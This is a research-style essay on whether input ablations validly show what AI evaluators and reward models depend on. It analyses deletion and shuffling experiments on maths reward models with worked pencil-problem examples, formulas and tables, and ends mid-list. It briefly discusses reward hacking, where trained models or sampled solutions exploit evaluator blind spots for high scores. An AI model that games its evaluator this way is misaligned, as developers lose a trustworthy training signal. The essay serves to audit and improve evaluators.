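# When Input Ablations Validly Show What an AI Evaluator Depends On

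## AI evaluators and the different meanings of "depends on"

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or ranks another model's output. Developers of large language models use evaluators to pick the best of several answers to a question and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a training procedure that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. It therefore matters what the evaluator's score depends on. Researchers often investigate this by input ablation, in which they remove or neutralise part of the input and see how the evaluator's output changes. But "depends on" has at least four meanings here, and deleting part of the input directly tests only one of them. If researchers delete the question, keep the answer and find that the score hardly moves, they may be right to conclude that the evaluator does not depend on the question, but it could still depend on it in one of the other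 senses.

Write $r(x, y)$ for the score that an evaluator gives to a response $y$ to a question $x$, where the response consists of steps $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, define the ideal score, for problems with a checkable answer, as a probability:

$$r_*(x, y) = P(y \text{ is correct} \mid x)$$

Correctness in this sense is a relation between a response and a question. Suppose $x$ is: "A box holds 6 pencils. Maya buys 4 boxes and gives away 5 pencils. How many does she have left?" Three possible responses will be useful throughout:

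- The correct response: 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19.
- The slip: 4 × 6 = 26. 26 − 5 = 21. The answer is 21.
- The misreading: 4 × 8 = 32. 32 − 5 = 27. The answer is 27.

A reader can spot the slip without seeing the question, but needs the box size in $x$ to spot the misreading, because its arithmetic is correct.

### What each kind of evaluator reads and returns

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole response. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built an early one. They fine-tuned a language model (the generator) on about 7,500 grade-school problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and labelled a solution correct if it ended in the right number. Then they trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that label from the problem and the solution together. With $z = 1$ for a correct response and $z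 = 0$ for an incorrect one, the usual loss for such training is

$$-\left[z \log r(x,y) + (1-z)\log(1 - r(x,y))\right]$$

so a score of 0.9 costs about 0.11 on a correct response and 2.30 on a wrong one. This loss pushes the verifier to use $x$ only so far as $x$ helps to separate right from wrong among the solutions that the generator happens to produce. If the generator mostly makes slips, checking sums will get the verifier most of the way. Cobbe and colleagues suspected something similar: verification stayed effective even with a verifier much smaller than the generator, which suggested to them that verifiers often use fairly coarse heuristics. The labels are crude too. "6 + 4 + 9 = 19" would count as a correct solution to the pencil problem.

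A process reward model scores each step given the question and the steps before it, so its output after step $k$ is $r(x, y_{1:k})$. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers marked about 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers trained a model to predict the mark at the end of each step, and stopped the supervision at the first wrong step. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied the step scores, so steps scoring 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 give a solution score of 0.90. Taking the minimum instead, here 0.95, performed almost as well. Xu and colleagues use only the score of the last step. This choice affects ablations. Under the product rule, deleting a step removes a factor no greater than one, so the product can rise even if the scores of the remaining steps don't change.

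Human labels are expensive, and many later process reward models do without them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the standard substitute, in which a model continues the solution from a given step many times and the step's label is the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer. If 6 of 8 continuations from "4 × 6 = 24" end at 19, the label is 0.75. This measures whether the model can still reach the answer, so a false step can get a fairly high label if the model often recovers from it.

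Some reward models write their verdict as text. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the outcome version receives the problem and solution with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and answers yes or no. The process version labels each step "correct" or "incorrect" and then gives an overall verdict, and a third version also writes a rationale before each step's verdict. All three versions receive the complete solution at the start, so deleting step 3 can change the verdict on step 1. This cannot happen in the left-to-right design of Lightman and colleagues, where a step's score uses nothing that comes after it.

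Many reward models learn from preferences instead of correctness labels. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the trainer fits

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Any amount that depends on $x$ alone cancels in the subtraction, so the training data do not pin it down. For these models a shift in the raw score after someone deletes the question may mean very little. A change in the gap between two responses is more informative.

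A language-model judge is a general language model with a grading prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three arrangements, in which the judge compares two answers, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution in the prompt. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, the GPT-4 of 2023 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. The count fell to 6 with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and to 3 with a reference solution. The sample is tiny and the judge is old. However, GPT-4 misgraded an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately, and this is relevant to dependence because Zheng and colleagues attribute the error to the answers in the prompt.

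Current prompts are written to prevent this. The judge prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) instructs the judge to give an integer score from 0 to 9 and to prioritize whether the output carries out the user's instruction. A prompt in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) instructs the judge to solve the problem first and to give a fluent response with a wrong answer a low score. These instructions show what the prompt's writer wants the score to depend on, but they are not evidence that it does. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes prompted judges without a structured protocol as prone to stylistic shortcuts.

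### Why researchers audit evaluators

The simplest use of an evaluator is best-of-N, which means sampling N responses and keeping the one the evaluator scores highest. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of a set of competition-style maths problems by choosing among 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, and they note that a system of this kind is "only as reliable as the reward model itself". Sampling more responses also exposes more of the evaluator's mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues found that results improved up to about 400 samples and then got worse. They attribute the decline to the growing risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier.

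An evaluator that ignored the box size would have no grounds for ranking the correct response above the misreading. Best-of-N would then choose between them by polish, length or chance. The problem matters more in reinforcement learning, because the trained model adapts to whatever the evaluator accepts. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set-up in which a judge's verdict becomes a reward of 1 or 0, and warns that weaker judges may accept overlong wrong answers and so mislead the training. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly notes that process reward models are learned and can be biased, miscalibrated and open to reward hacking (high reward without the behaviour that the developers wanted). Xu and colleagues found that removing the question left reward scores largely unchanged, which is some reason to worry that evaluators neglect the question in particular.

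### Ablation, training distribution and faithfulness

The most common ablation is the deletion test, in which the auditor removes part of the input and scores the rest with the unchanged evaluator. Other ablations replace that part with something else, such as a mask token or different text.

How the evaluator responds to an ablated input depends partly on its training distribution, meaning which kinds of input were in its training data and how often each appeared. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues was trained on grade-school problems, each followed by one of the generator's solutions. A solution without a problem before it is off-distribution, meaning that such inputs were absent or very rare in training. A process reward model trained on partial solutions has been trained on many inputs that end after step 2, but hardly any that start there. The training distribution is harder to pin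 down for a judge, because its developers trained it on an enormous mixture of text. That mixture surely includes some answers without questions, though perhaps few under a heading that indicates a question.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that generative reward models, which write out their judgments, generalise better to unfamiliar datasets than models that only output a number. This is only weak evidence that they can handle inputs with the question deleted, because the unfamiliar datasets still include questions.

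"This evaluator ignores the question" is an explanation of a model's behaviour, and it is faithful to the extent that it accurately reports what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A judge might write "each box holds 6 pencils, so 27 is wrong" beside a low score. The remark is true and plausible, but the score may have come from something else, such as the brevity of the response. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs.

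Researchers in this field have long used deletion to check existing explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) lists it as one way to do so: researchers remove one feature and see whether the change in output matches the importance that the explanation assigned to it. But someone who deletes the question from an evaluator's input usually has no explanation to check. They treat the change in score as the explanation, and then need to argue that it is faithful.

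### Four questions about the question

"Does the score depend on the question?" can mean any of the following.

1. Does this fixed evaluator's output change under this exact edit? Compute $r(x,y) - r(\tilde{x},y)$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the edited question, possibly empty.
2. Does its score on realistic inputs vary with the question's content? Estimate the average of $|r(x,y) - r(x',y)|$ over other questions $x'$ that could realistically stand before $y$.
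3. Does the rest of the input already carry enough information to predict the label? Train a new model $g(y)$ that never sees $x$, and compare its accuracy with the base rate and with a model trained on both parts.
4. Through which internal states does the question act? Copy an internal state $h$ from the run on $(x,y)$ into the run on $(x',y)$, and compute the share of the score difference that this restores:

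$$\frac{r(x',y;\, h \leftarrow h(x,y)) - r(x',y)}{r(x,y) - r(x',y)}$$

An answer to question 1 is hard to get wrong, because it only compares two outputs of the same function, but it is also narrow. Suppose an evaluator gives the correct response 0.90 and the misreading 0.10, but gives both 0.85 when the question is missing. Deleting the question changes the correct response's score by 0.05 and the misreading's by 0.75. An auditor who averaged over mostly correct responses would report that the question hardly matters, even though the evaluator needs it to give the misreading a low score.

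Question 2 is what "dependence" or "reliance" will mean from here on. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a well-known measure of this type, which they call model reliance. Translated to evaluators, it keeps each response $y$ with its label $z$, takes the question $x'$ from an independently drawn example, and divides the new expected loss $L$ by the original one:

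$$MR = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(r(x',y),\, z\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(r(x,y),\, z\big)}$$

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles when the questions are scrambled. A good evaluator should do badly on the scrambled pairs, because it should give a pencil solution a low score under a question about trains, while the old label is still "correct". The scrambled questions are all real, but the pairs may be odd, and question 2 requires pairs that could occur. Changing the box size from 6 to 8 gives such a pair. The change makes the misreading right and the correct response wrong, so an evaluator that depends on the question in the intended way should reverse its ranking. Fisher and colleagues stress that equally accurate models can rely on quite different information, so a result for one evaluator may not hold for another trained on the same data.

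The procedure in question 3 is a partial-input baseline, and it comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis sentence. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple classifier could label many hypotheses correctly without seeing the premise, and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran such baselines on ten datasets. The result of a partial-input baseline describes the data. If most wrong solutions in a training set contain slips, $g(y)$ will do well, and an evaluator trained on the same set could ignore $x$ with little loss of accuracy, but the baseline doesn't show whether it does.

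Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this gap. On SNLI, a standard inference dataset, their hypothesis-only model reached 70% accuracy and their full-input model 91%. They then picked examples that a partial-input or simple word-counting model had got right, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the true label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. The full-input model got 76% to 90% of the rewritten examples right for five of the six kinds of label change, and 42% for the sixth, from "neutral" to "entailment". So the full-input model used the premise, though unevenly, on data where the hypothesis alone was often enough to predict the label.

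The failure of a partial-input baseline also doesn't prove that a task requires inference. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) hid the label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Neither word reveals the label by itself, but a model that sees both can identify it without any inference. An evaluator could take a similar shortcut by checking whether the numbers in a response also appear in the question. Its score would depend on the question, and it would catch the misreading because there is no 8 in $x$, but it would not be checking the reasoning.

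Question 4 applies only when $r(x,y)$ and $r(x',y)$ differ, because otherwise the ratio is undefined. Activation patching, the technique of copying states between runs, requires access to the evaluator's internals, so an auditor cannot use it on a judge available only through a company's interface. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) uses it to test explanations that language models write for their own answers. In an evaluator, patching could help to separate a route that compares the box size with the first step from one that only detects whether any question is present. Both routes would make the score respond to a deletion, but only the first could distinguish the misreading from the correct response.

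## What happens when questions and steps are deleted from reward models

Xu and colleagues tested what reward models base their scores on when judging mathematical reasoning, mainly by deleting parts of the input. Removing the question changed little, and they conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is coherent. But when they paired solutions with the wrong questions, nearly all the benefit of using three of the four reward models disappeared. That seems unlikely if the question matters as little as the deletions suggest.

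### Four reward models, six edits and three measures

Two of the four are process reward models from the Skywork-o1-Open-PRM family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two, an outcome reward model and a process reward model, come from a project called RLHFlow and are built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

The Skywork models scored solutions from Qwen2.5-Math, a maths-focused model that already solves most of the easier problems. The Llama reward models scored solutions from a much weaker model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The problems came from GSM8K (the grade-school problems of Cobbe and colleagues), MATH500 (500 competition problems), OlympiadBench, GaoKao-2023-En and Minerva Math.

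Applied to the pencil problem and its correct response, "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19", the six edits look like this:

- Question removed: the evaluator sees the response and nothing else.
- First half of the steps removed: "24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19" remains.
- Last half removed: "4 × 6 = 24" remains.
- All steps removed: only the final answer, 19, remains.
- Questions shuffled: the response follows some other problem, perhaps one about trains.
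- Numbers changed: random values replace those in the question, so a box might now hold 11 pencils.

Xu and colleagues measured the effects in three ways. They computed the absolute change in score, $|r - r^*|$, where $r^*$ is the score after the edit. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between the order of the candidate solutions before and after the edit, which is 1 if the order is unchanged and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They also ran best-of-N with the edited inputs to see how often the top-scoring candidate was correct.

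The absolute changes and rank correlations are for the smaller Skywork model only. The absolute changes are based on 32 solutions to each question, and the rank correlations are for MATH500 and OlympiadBench. The best-of-N results cover all four reward models but leave out two of the edits (removing all steps and changing the numbers).

### Score changes and rank correlations

Of the four deletions, removing the question generally changed the scores least. Removing the last half of the steps often changed them more than removing the first half, and leaving only the answer changed them most, especially on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Xu and colleagues take the size of the change as a measure of importance and infer that the question is less important than the reasoning steps. However, a bare answer is also a much stranger input than a solution without its question.

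Among the three edits to the question, removal again had the smallest effect. Shuffling had a moderate effect, and changing the numbers had the largest, especially on GSM8K. This is roughly what a good evaluator should do. If the edited question says a box holds 11 pencils, "4 × 6 = 24" is the wrong first step and the score should fall sharply. Changing a few digits moved the scores more than deleting the whole question, which is a reason to doubt that deletion shows how much the question matters.

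Xu and colleagues also pool the absolute changes for correct and incorrect solutions, so a small typical change could hide a large one on misreadings. And taking absolute values hides the direction of each change.

Rank correlation avoids some of this because it ignores any shift that all the candidates share. Removing the question gave the highest correlation of the edits, and removing the first half of the steps gave a much lower one. The correlation also rose as the number of candidates increased from 4 to 32, which Xu and colleagues interpret as more consistent ranking in larger sets. Part of the rise may come from the number of candidates alone. If two sets of scores are normally distributed with a true correlation of 0.8, the expected Spearman coefficient is about 0.67 with 4 candidates and 0.77 with 32.

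It is also unclear how much the evaluator's ranking of the candidates matters here. The generator in this test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, gets 83.2% of MATH500 right without any selection. On most of these questions a majority of the candidates are probably correct, so the correlation largely reflects how the evaluator ranks correct solutions against each other. It could rank them by length or tidiness, whether or not it sees the question.

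### How much of the gain from selection survives

Best-of-N accuracy is closer to what evaluators are for. The raw accuracies are easy to misread, however, because most of each figure comes from the generator. With the smaller Skywork model and 16 candidates, average accuracy is 66.5% with the intact evaluator and 66.1% with the question removed, which looks like no difference at all. But the generator scores 64.4% with no selection, so the evaluator contributed only 2.1 points in the first place. A fairer figure is the share of the gain that survives the edit:

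$$\text{share} = \frac{a_{\text{edited}} - a_{\text{unselected}}}{a_{\text{intact}} - a_{\text{unselected}}}$$

where $a$ is average accuracy over GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. A share of 100% means that the edit did no harm, and 0% means that the evaluator might as well not have been there. Here are the results at the largest N for each reward model, with the share in brackets:

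| Evaluator | Unselected | Intact | Question removed | First half removed | Last half removed | Questions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 (81%) | 65.5 (52%) | 64.6 (10%) | 65.4 (48%) |
| Skywork 7B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 (93%) | 66.4 (67%) | 65.5 (37%) | 64.5 (3%) |
| Llama outcome model, N = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 (71%) | 32.2 (71%) | 32.6 (75%) | 24.0 (−8%) |
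| Llama process model, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 (77%) | 30.8 (73%) | 29.7 (60%) | 23.2 (−20%) |

(For the larger Skywork model, Xu and colleagues print averages of 64.5 with the last half removed and 64.7 with questions shuffled. The accuracies on the four datasets actually average 65.5 and 64.5, and the table uses those.)

The Llama rows are the informative ones because the evaluator improved accuracy there. Selection with the outcome reward model raised accuracy by 10.4 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points. Xu and colleagues call this loss minor, but it is as large as the loss from removing the first half of the solution and slightly larger than that from removing the last half. The results for this evaluator therefore don't support the claim that the question is less important than the steps.

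The Skywork shares are much less reliable. The paper gives no error bars, and an accuracy of 85% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of problems alone. Comparing two selections on the same problems is more precise, but differences of a few tenths of a point are still weak evidence. For the smaller Skywork model, the share that survives removal of the question is 50% with 4 candidates, 89% with 8 and 81% with 16. On MATH500, this model even chose better without the question at all three candidate counts (by 0.4, 1.8 and 0.6 points), which is probably noise. On GSM8K, the generator is right 95.7% of the time without help, so no evaluator could add much.

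The baseline is also uncertain, because Xu and colleagues do not state how the generator produced the unselected solutions. If it always took the most likely next word, it would probably do better than a random pick from the varied samples that best-of-N uses. They remark that the Llama outcome model with shuffled questions, at 24.0, is "even worse than the baseline of 24.8", but a random pick might do equally badly. If a random pick scored 22, the evaluator's gain would be 13.2 points, and it would still keep far more of that gain with the question removed (77%) than with questions shuffled (15%).

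### A missing question and a wrong question

An evaluator that ignored the question would compute the same score whatever stood in its place:

$$r(x,y) = r(\varnothing,y) = r(x',y)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the blank and $x'$ is some other question. Removing and shuffling would then both leave best-of-N accuracy where it was. For the Llama outcome model the three accuracies are 35.2, 32.2 and 24.0, so the content of the question certainly reaches the score. "The question matters little" does not follow from the small effect of deleting it.

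A perfect evaluator's best-of-N performance would also collapse under shuffling, so the collapse isn't a sign of fragility. Given the pencil solutions and a question about trains, a perfect evaluator would score all the solutions near zero because none of them answers that question. Its choice among them would then be arbitrary, and best-of-N would be no better than picking at random.

With no question at all, the best that any evaluator can do is to average over the questions that the response might be answering:

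$$r_0(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_*(X,y) \mid y\,\big]$$

where $X$ is the unknown question. The slip would still get a score near zero, but the misreading would not. If most of the generator's wrong solutions contain slips, then even a perfect evaluator would keep most of its gain after the deletion. Nobody knows the proportion for Llama 3.2's solutions, so there is no telling whether 71% is more or less than a good evaluator should keep.

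Deleting steps raises a similar problem. The Llama outcome model keeps between 71% and 75% of its gain whether it loses the question, the first half of the solution or the last half, which normally includes the final answer. These parts seem to contain overlapping information, so the evaluator can partly make up for the loss of any one of them. That explanation is more natural than concluding that the question is unimportant, because the same reasoning would make the answer and everything else in the input unimportant too.

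Xu and colleagues explain the shuffling result by proposing that reward models check consistency, both within the solution and between the solution and the question. On this account, removing the question does little harm because a blank cannot contradict the solution, whereas a wrong question contradicts nearly every line. They write that consistency between question and solution "remains crucial". Their account fits their data and could well be right. The code-word example of Feng and colleagues showed that a model can use both parts of its input without doing the inference that the task seems to require.

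Some of their claims go further, though. They write that the stable accuracy without the question suggests that the reward model does not rely on the problem statement to evaluate responses. The results with shuffled questions contradict this. Their title also contrasts consistency with causality, but testing that contrast requires responses that agree with the question and with themselves and are still wrong, which none of the six edits produces. For the pencil problem, one such response would be "6 + 4 = 10. 10 − 5 = 5. The answer is 5." All its numbers come from the question and its arithmetic is correct, but it adds where it should multiply. An evaluator that only checked consistency would accept it. Some of the sampled solutions must contain mistakes like this, but Xu and colleagues do not report results for them separately.

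### Why deleting the question might do so little harm

The obvious explanation is that the evaluator learned to judge responses with little regard to the question. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that preference training encourages this, because it widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses without taking the prompts into account. The Llama models do not ignore the question entirely, but other models may come close. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, paired solutions with unrelated questions. Scores from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model fell sharply, while those from another process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, barely moved. The Skywork result agrees with the 3% in the table for the same model. Because the two models differ, it is too early to generalize about reward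 models.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, ran a test closer in design to the original, on a different kind of evaluator. This evaluator is a 27-billion-parameter language model that reads a problem in ordinary English and its translation into a formal language, and estimates whether the translation is faithful. They scored each of 950 translations with its own problem, with the problem removed and with a problem from another translation. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good translation outscores a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.960 with the right problem, 0.781 with none and 0.532 with a wrong one. The evaluator therefore kept 61% of its advantage over guessing without the problem, but only 7% with a wrong problem. This pattern is much like that of the Llama outcome model.

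Singh and colleagues interpret the result in nearly the opposite way to Xu and colleagues. They point out that an evaluator that ignored the problem would do equally well in both conditions, and conclude that theirs reads the problem and compares the translation with it. They also grant that some bad translations look odd on their own, so the evaluator can catch those without the problem. They seem right that the evaluator doesn't ignore the problem, but the result is weaker evidence that it compares the two texts carefully, because an evaluator that only checked whether they were about the same thing would also do worse with a wrong problem.

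The trouble with deletion is clearer in an earlier version of the evaluator, which Singh and colleagues had not yet trained on bad translations that differ from good ones by a single small edit. Its AUROC was 0.932 with the right problem, 0.859 with no problem and 0.557 with a wrong one. Judged by deletion, this version depends on the problem much less than the final version does, but the two depend on it about equally when judged by the wrong problem.

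Another possibility is that the response restates the question. Solutions often begin with something like "Maya buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils", which lets the evaluator recover most of the question from the response. Deleting the question would then do little harm, while a wrong question would contradict the restatement. This would explain the pattern even if the evaluator relied heavily on the question's content. But the restatement would not help the evaluator catch a misreading, because a solution that misreads the question will usually restate it wrongly too.

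The evaluator may instead have a learned default for missing text. A blank question is off-distribution for most of these models, and the evaluator might respond as though some suitable question were there. Restatement and a default predict the same results for all the edits that Xu and colleagues tried. Terse solutions that don't restate the question would distinguish the two explanations, because only a default could still make up for the missing question. Xu and colleagues removed one part at a time, and removing two together would also help. If the early steps carry the question's content, then removing both the question and the first half should lower the Llama outcome model's result by much more than 6.0 points, the sum of the two separate losses.

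Finally, the measure may be insensitive. Best-of-N accuracy can only change on questions where some candidates are right and others wrong. It is also blind to anything that the question adds equally to the score of every response. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, study a use of reward models where such amounts count, namely picking the best responses from a pool that covers many prompts. They tested six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on general assistant tasks. With the real prompts, a model's average score for the responses to a prompt correlated with the average human rating at between 0.40 and 0.58. When they put one fixed generic instruction in place of every prompt, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. So the loss of the prompt did great damage to a comparison that best-of-N never makes. (They note that the generic instruction may itself shift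 the input distribution, so the drop is open to the same objection as a deletion.)

The shuffling result is ambiguous because Xu and colleagues do not state whether all the candidates for a question received the same wrong question. If they did, the comparison was fair, and the evaluator could not distinguish between the candidates. If each candidate received a different wrong question, some would have clashed with theirs more than others, and this alone could scramble the ranking. The effect could be large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that wrong prompts lowered the scores of their six models by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average, and that swapping one wrong prompt for another moved a response's score about as much as swapping the response. The shuffling result would still show that the evaluator does not ignore the question entirely, since shuffling would not affect an evaluator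 that did, but it could overstate how much a single wrong question shared by all candidates harms the ranking.

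## How distribution shift gets into the score change

When an auditor deletes the question, the evaluator loses the information in it. The evaluator also receives an input with no question, which may never have occurred in its training data. Both changes can affect the score, and simple algebra separates their effects.

### The content term and the blank term

Let $\bar r(y)$ be the average score that the evaluator gives to response $y$ over the questions $X'$ that could realistically stand before it, so $\bar r(y) = \mathbb{E}[r(X',y)]$. Adding and subtracting this average splits the score change into two parts:

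$$r(x,y) - r(\varnothing,y) = \underbrace{r(x,y) - \bar r(y)}_{\text{content term}} + \underbrace{\bar r(y) - r(\varnothing,y)}_{\text{blank term}}$$

The content term compares the evaluator's score on the real question with its scores on other realistic questions. If the evaluator ignores what questions say, these scores are all the same and the content term is zero. The blank term does not contain $x$, so it is the same whichever question the auditor deleted and can't show whether the score depends on what the question says. An evaluator that ignores what questions say can still have a large blank term if an empty field lowers its scores for some other reason.

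Averaging over many examples doesn't get rid of the blank term. For a given response, the content term averages to zero over the realistic questions, because that is what subtracting an average does. The mean signed change is then the blank term and nothing else. Squaring the changes before averaging is better, but the blank term is still there:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(X',y) - r(\varnothing,y))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big[r(X',y)\big] + \big(\bar r(y) - r(\varnothing,y)\big)^2$$

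The variance is a reasonable measure of dependence on content, but an auditor who compares each real question only with a blank measures only the sum and cannot tell how much of it is variance.

### Two evaluators in the wrong order

Suppose the pencil problem has a second version in which each box holds 8 pencils, and the two versions are equally common. The correct response to the original is wrong for the second version, where the misreading is right.

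Evaluator A behaves like the one in the first section: 0.9 for a response that matches the question, 0.1 for one that doesn't, and 0.85 for either when the question is blank. Evaluator B gives 0.9 to both responses under both questions, so it ignores the question's content completely. However, an empty question field looks like a broken template, and B gives 0.4 to anything that follows one. Here is what happens when an auditor deletes the original question:

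| Evaluator and response | Original question | Average over both questions | Blank | Content term | Blank term | Score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct response | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.40 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| A, misreading | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.85 | −0.40 | −0.35 | −0.75 |
| B, correct response | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| B, misreading | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

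B doesn't depend on the question's content at all, so its whole score change is blank term. On the correct response, that change makes B look ten times as dependent on the question as A. A does depend on the content, but its blank term happens to cancel most of the effect. Deleting the question can therefore hide an evaluator's dependence on it, or make an evaluator look dependent when it isn't.

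On the misreading, A's score changes by 0.75 and B's by 0.5, so deletion now ranks the two correctly, though B's change is as spurious as before. If an auditor tests a mixture of the two responses and averages the absolute changes, A gets $0.75 - 0.7p$, where $p$ is the share of correct responses, and B gets 0.5. A ranks as more dependent only if $p$ is below about 36%. A would get 0.17 with Qwen2.5-Math's 83.2% on MATH500 and 0.58 with Llama 3.2's average of 24.8%, so the auditor's choice of generator would reverse the ranking. The choice of summary statistic also matters, because averaging squared changes would rank A higher as long as $p$ is below 56%.

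Measuring the gap between the two responses' scores would have given the right verdict here, since deletion shrinks A's gap from 0.8 to zero and leaves B's at zero. But this works only because each evaluator's blank term is the same for both responses, and there is little reason to expect that of real evaluators. Deleting the question might well change the score of a terse response more than the score of one that restates the question, and the blank term would then also affect rankings and best-of-N selection.

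For reward models trained on preferences, comparing score gaps is nearly obligatory anyway, because the training data don't determine any offset $C(x)$ that depends only on the question. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this offset by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. But if no training pair has a blank question, the penalty doesn't determine $C(\varnothing)$.

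### Is there any ambiguity about a fixed model?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, wrote about text classifiers, but their argument also applies to evaluators. They first argue that when someone replaces some features and a single trained model's prediction changes, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. They are rejecting a common objection to ablation, which they trace to Sara Hooker and colleagues, that when a model does worse on ablated inputs, nobody can tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar input. The model might have predicted something else if its training data had included such inputs, but then it would have been a different model.

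This reply seems partly right, since the score change is the effect of deleting the question from this evaluator's input. But the blank term remains, because $\bar r(y)$ comes from the same evaluator with the same weights. Finding how much of the change is due to the blank requires other inputs, not a differently trained model. It is still unclear whether the effect of deletion reflects the question's content.

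Hase and colleagues argue that when people hear that a word was important to a prediction, they expect this to reflect what the model learned from its data. They call an explanation that conveys some other kind of information "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg. Off-distribution inputs cause misalignment because the training data provide little information about what the output on them should be. The output then depends heavily on the model's prior (roughly, its tendencies before it learns the task) and on the random seed, which sets such things as the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

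They illustrate this with BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with MASK, a placeholder token. Each input is one word long, so the replaced input is always a lone MASK, which never occurred in the sentiment data. Suppose the model is 97% confident that "excellent" is positive and 97% confident that "dreadful" is negative. If one seed makes it 90% confident that MASK is positive, "excellent" gets an importance of 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07 and "dreadful" gets 0.97 − 0.10 = 0.87. If another seed makes it 90% confident that MASK is negative, the two importances swap, even though the model learned the same thing about both words.

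Blanking the question is like replacing tokens with MASK in a deletion test, except that the response is still there and training does constrain how the evaluator scores it. Hase and colleagues leave direct measurement of how much the seed and the prior matter to future work, but reward models provide some evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 of them for each task and model size, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. On familiar data, the 25 were almost equally accurate (for the 3-billion-parameter models on summaries, 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). But two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 samples more than half the time, though some of these responses may have been nearly tied. The models also agreed less about responses from a language model trained by reinforcement learning against one of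 them, which is a clearer case of distribution shift.

The prior from pretraining also affects the scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama favoured words related to achievement and freedom, while models based on Gemma favoured words related to love and friendship. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings. Neither study deleted a question, but they make it plausible that $r(\varnothing,y)$ partly reflects the developers' choice of base model.

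### Five ways to remove text

If the unfamiliar input is the problem, some ways of removing text may be better than others. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, both with a little over 100 million parameters, on the inference dataset SNLI and on SST-2, which consists of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in one of five ways:

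- Attention mask: the tokens keep their places, but the model's attention skips them.
- MASK token: the placeholder stands in for each removed token.
- Slice-out: the tokens disappear and the rest closes up. This is plain deletion.
- Zero vector: zeros replace the numbers that represent each removed token inside the model.
- Marginalisation: a language model fills the gaps with likely words several times, and the classifier's predictions are combined over the fillings.

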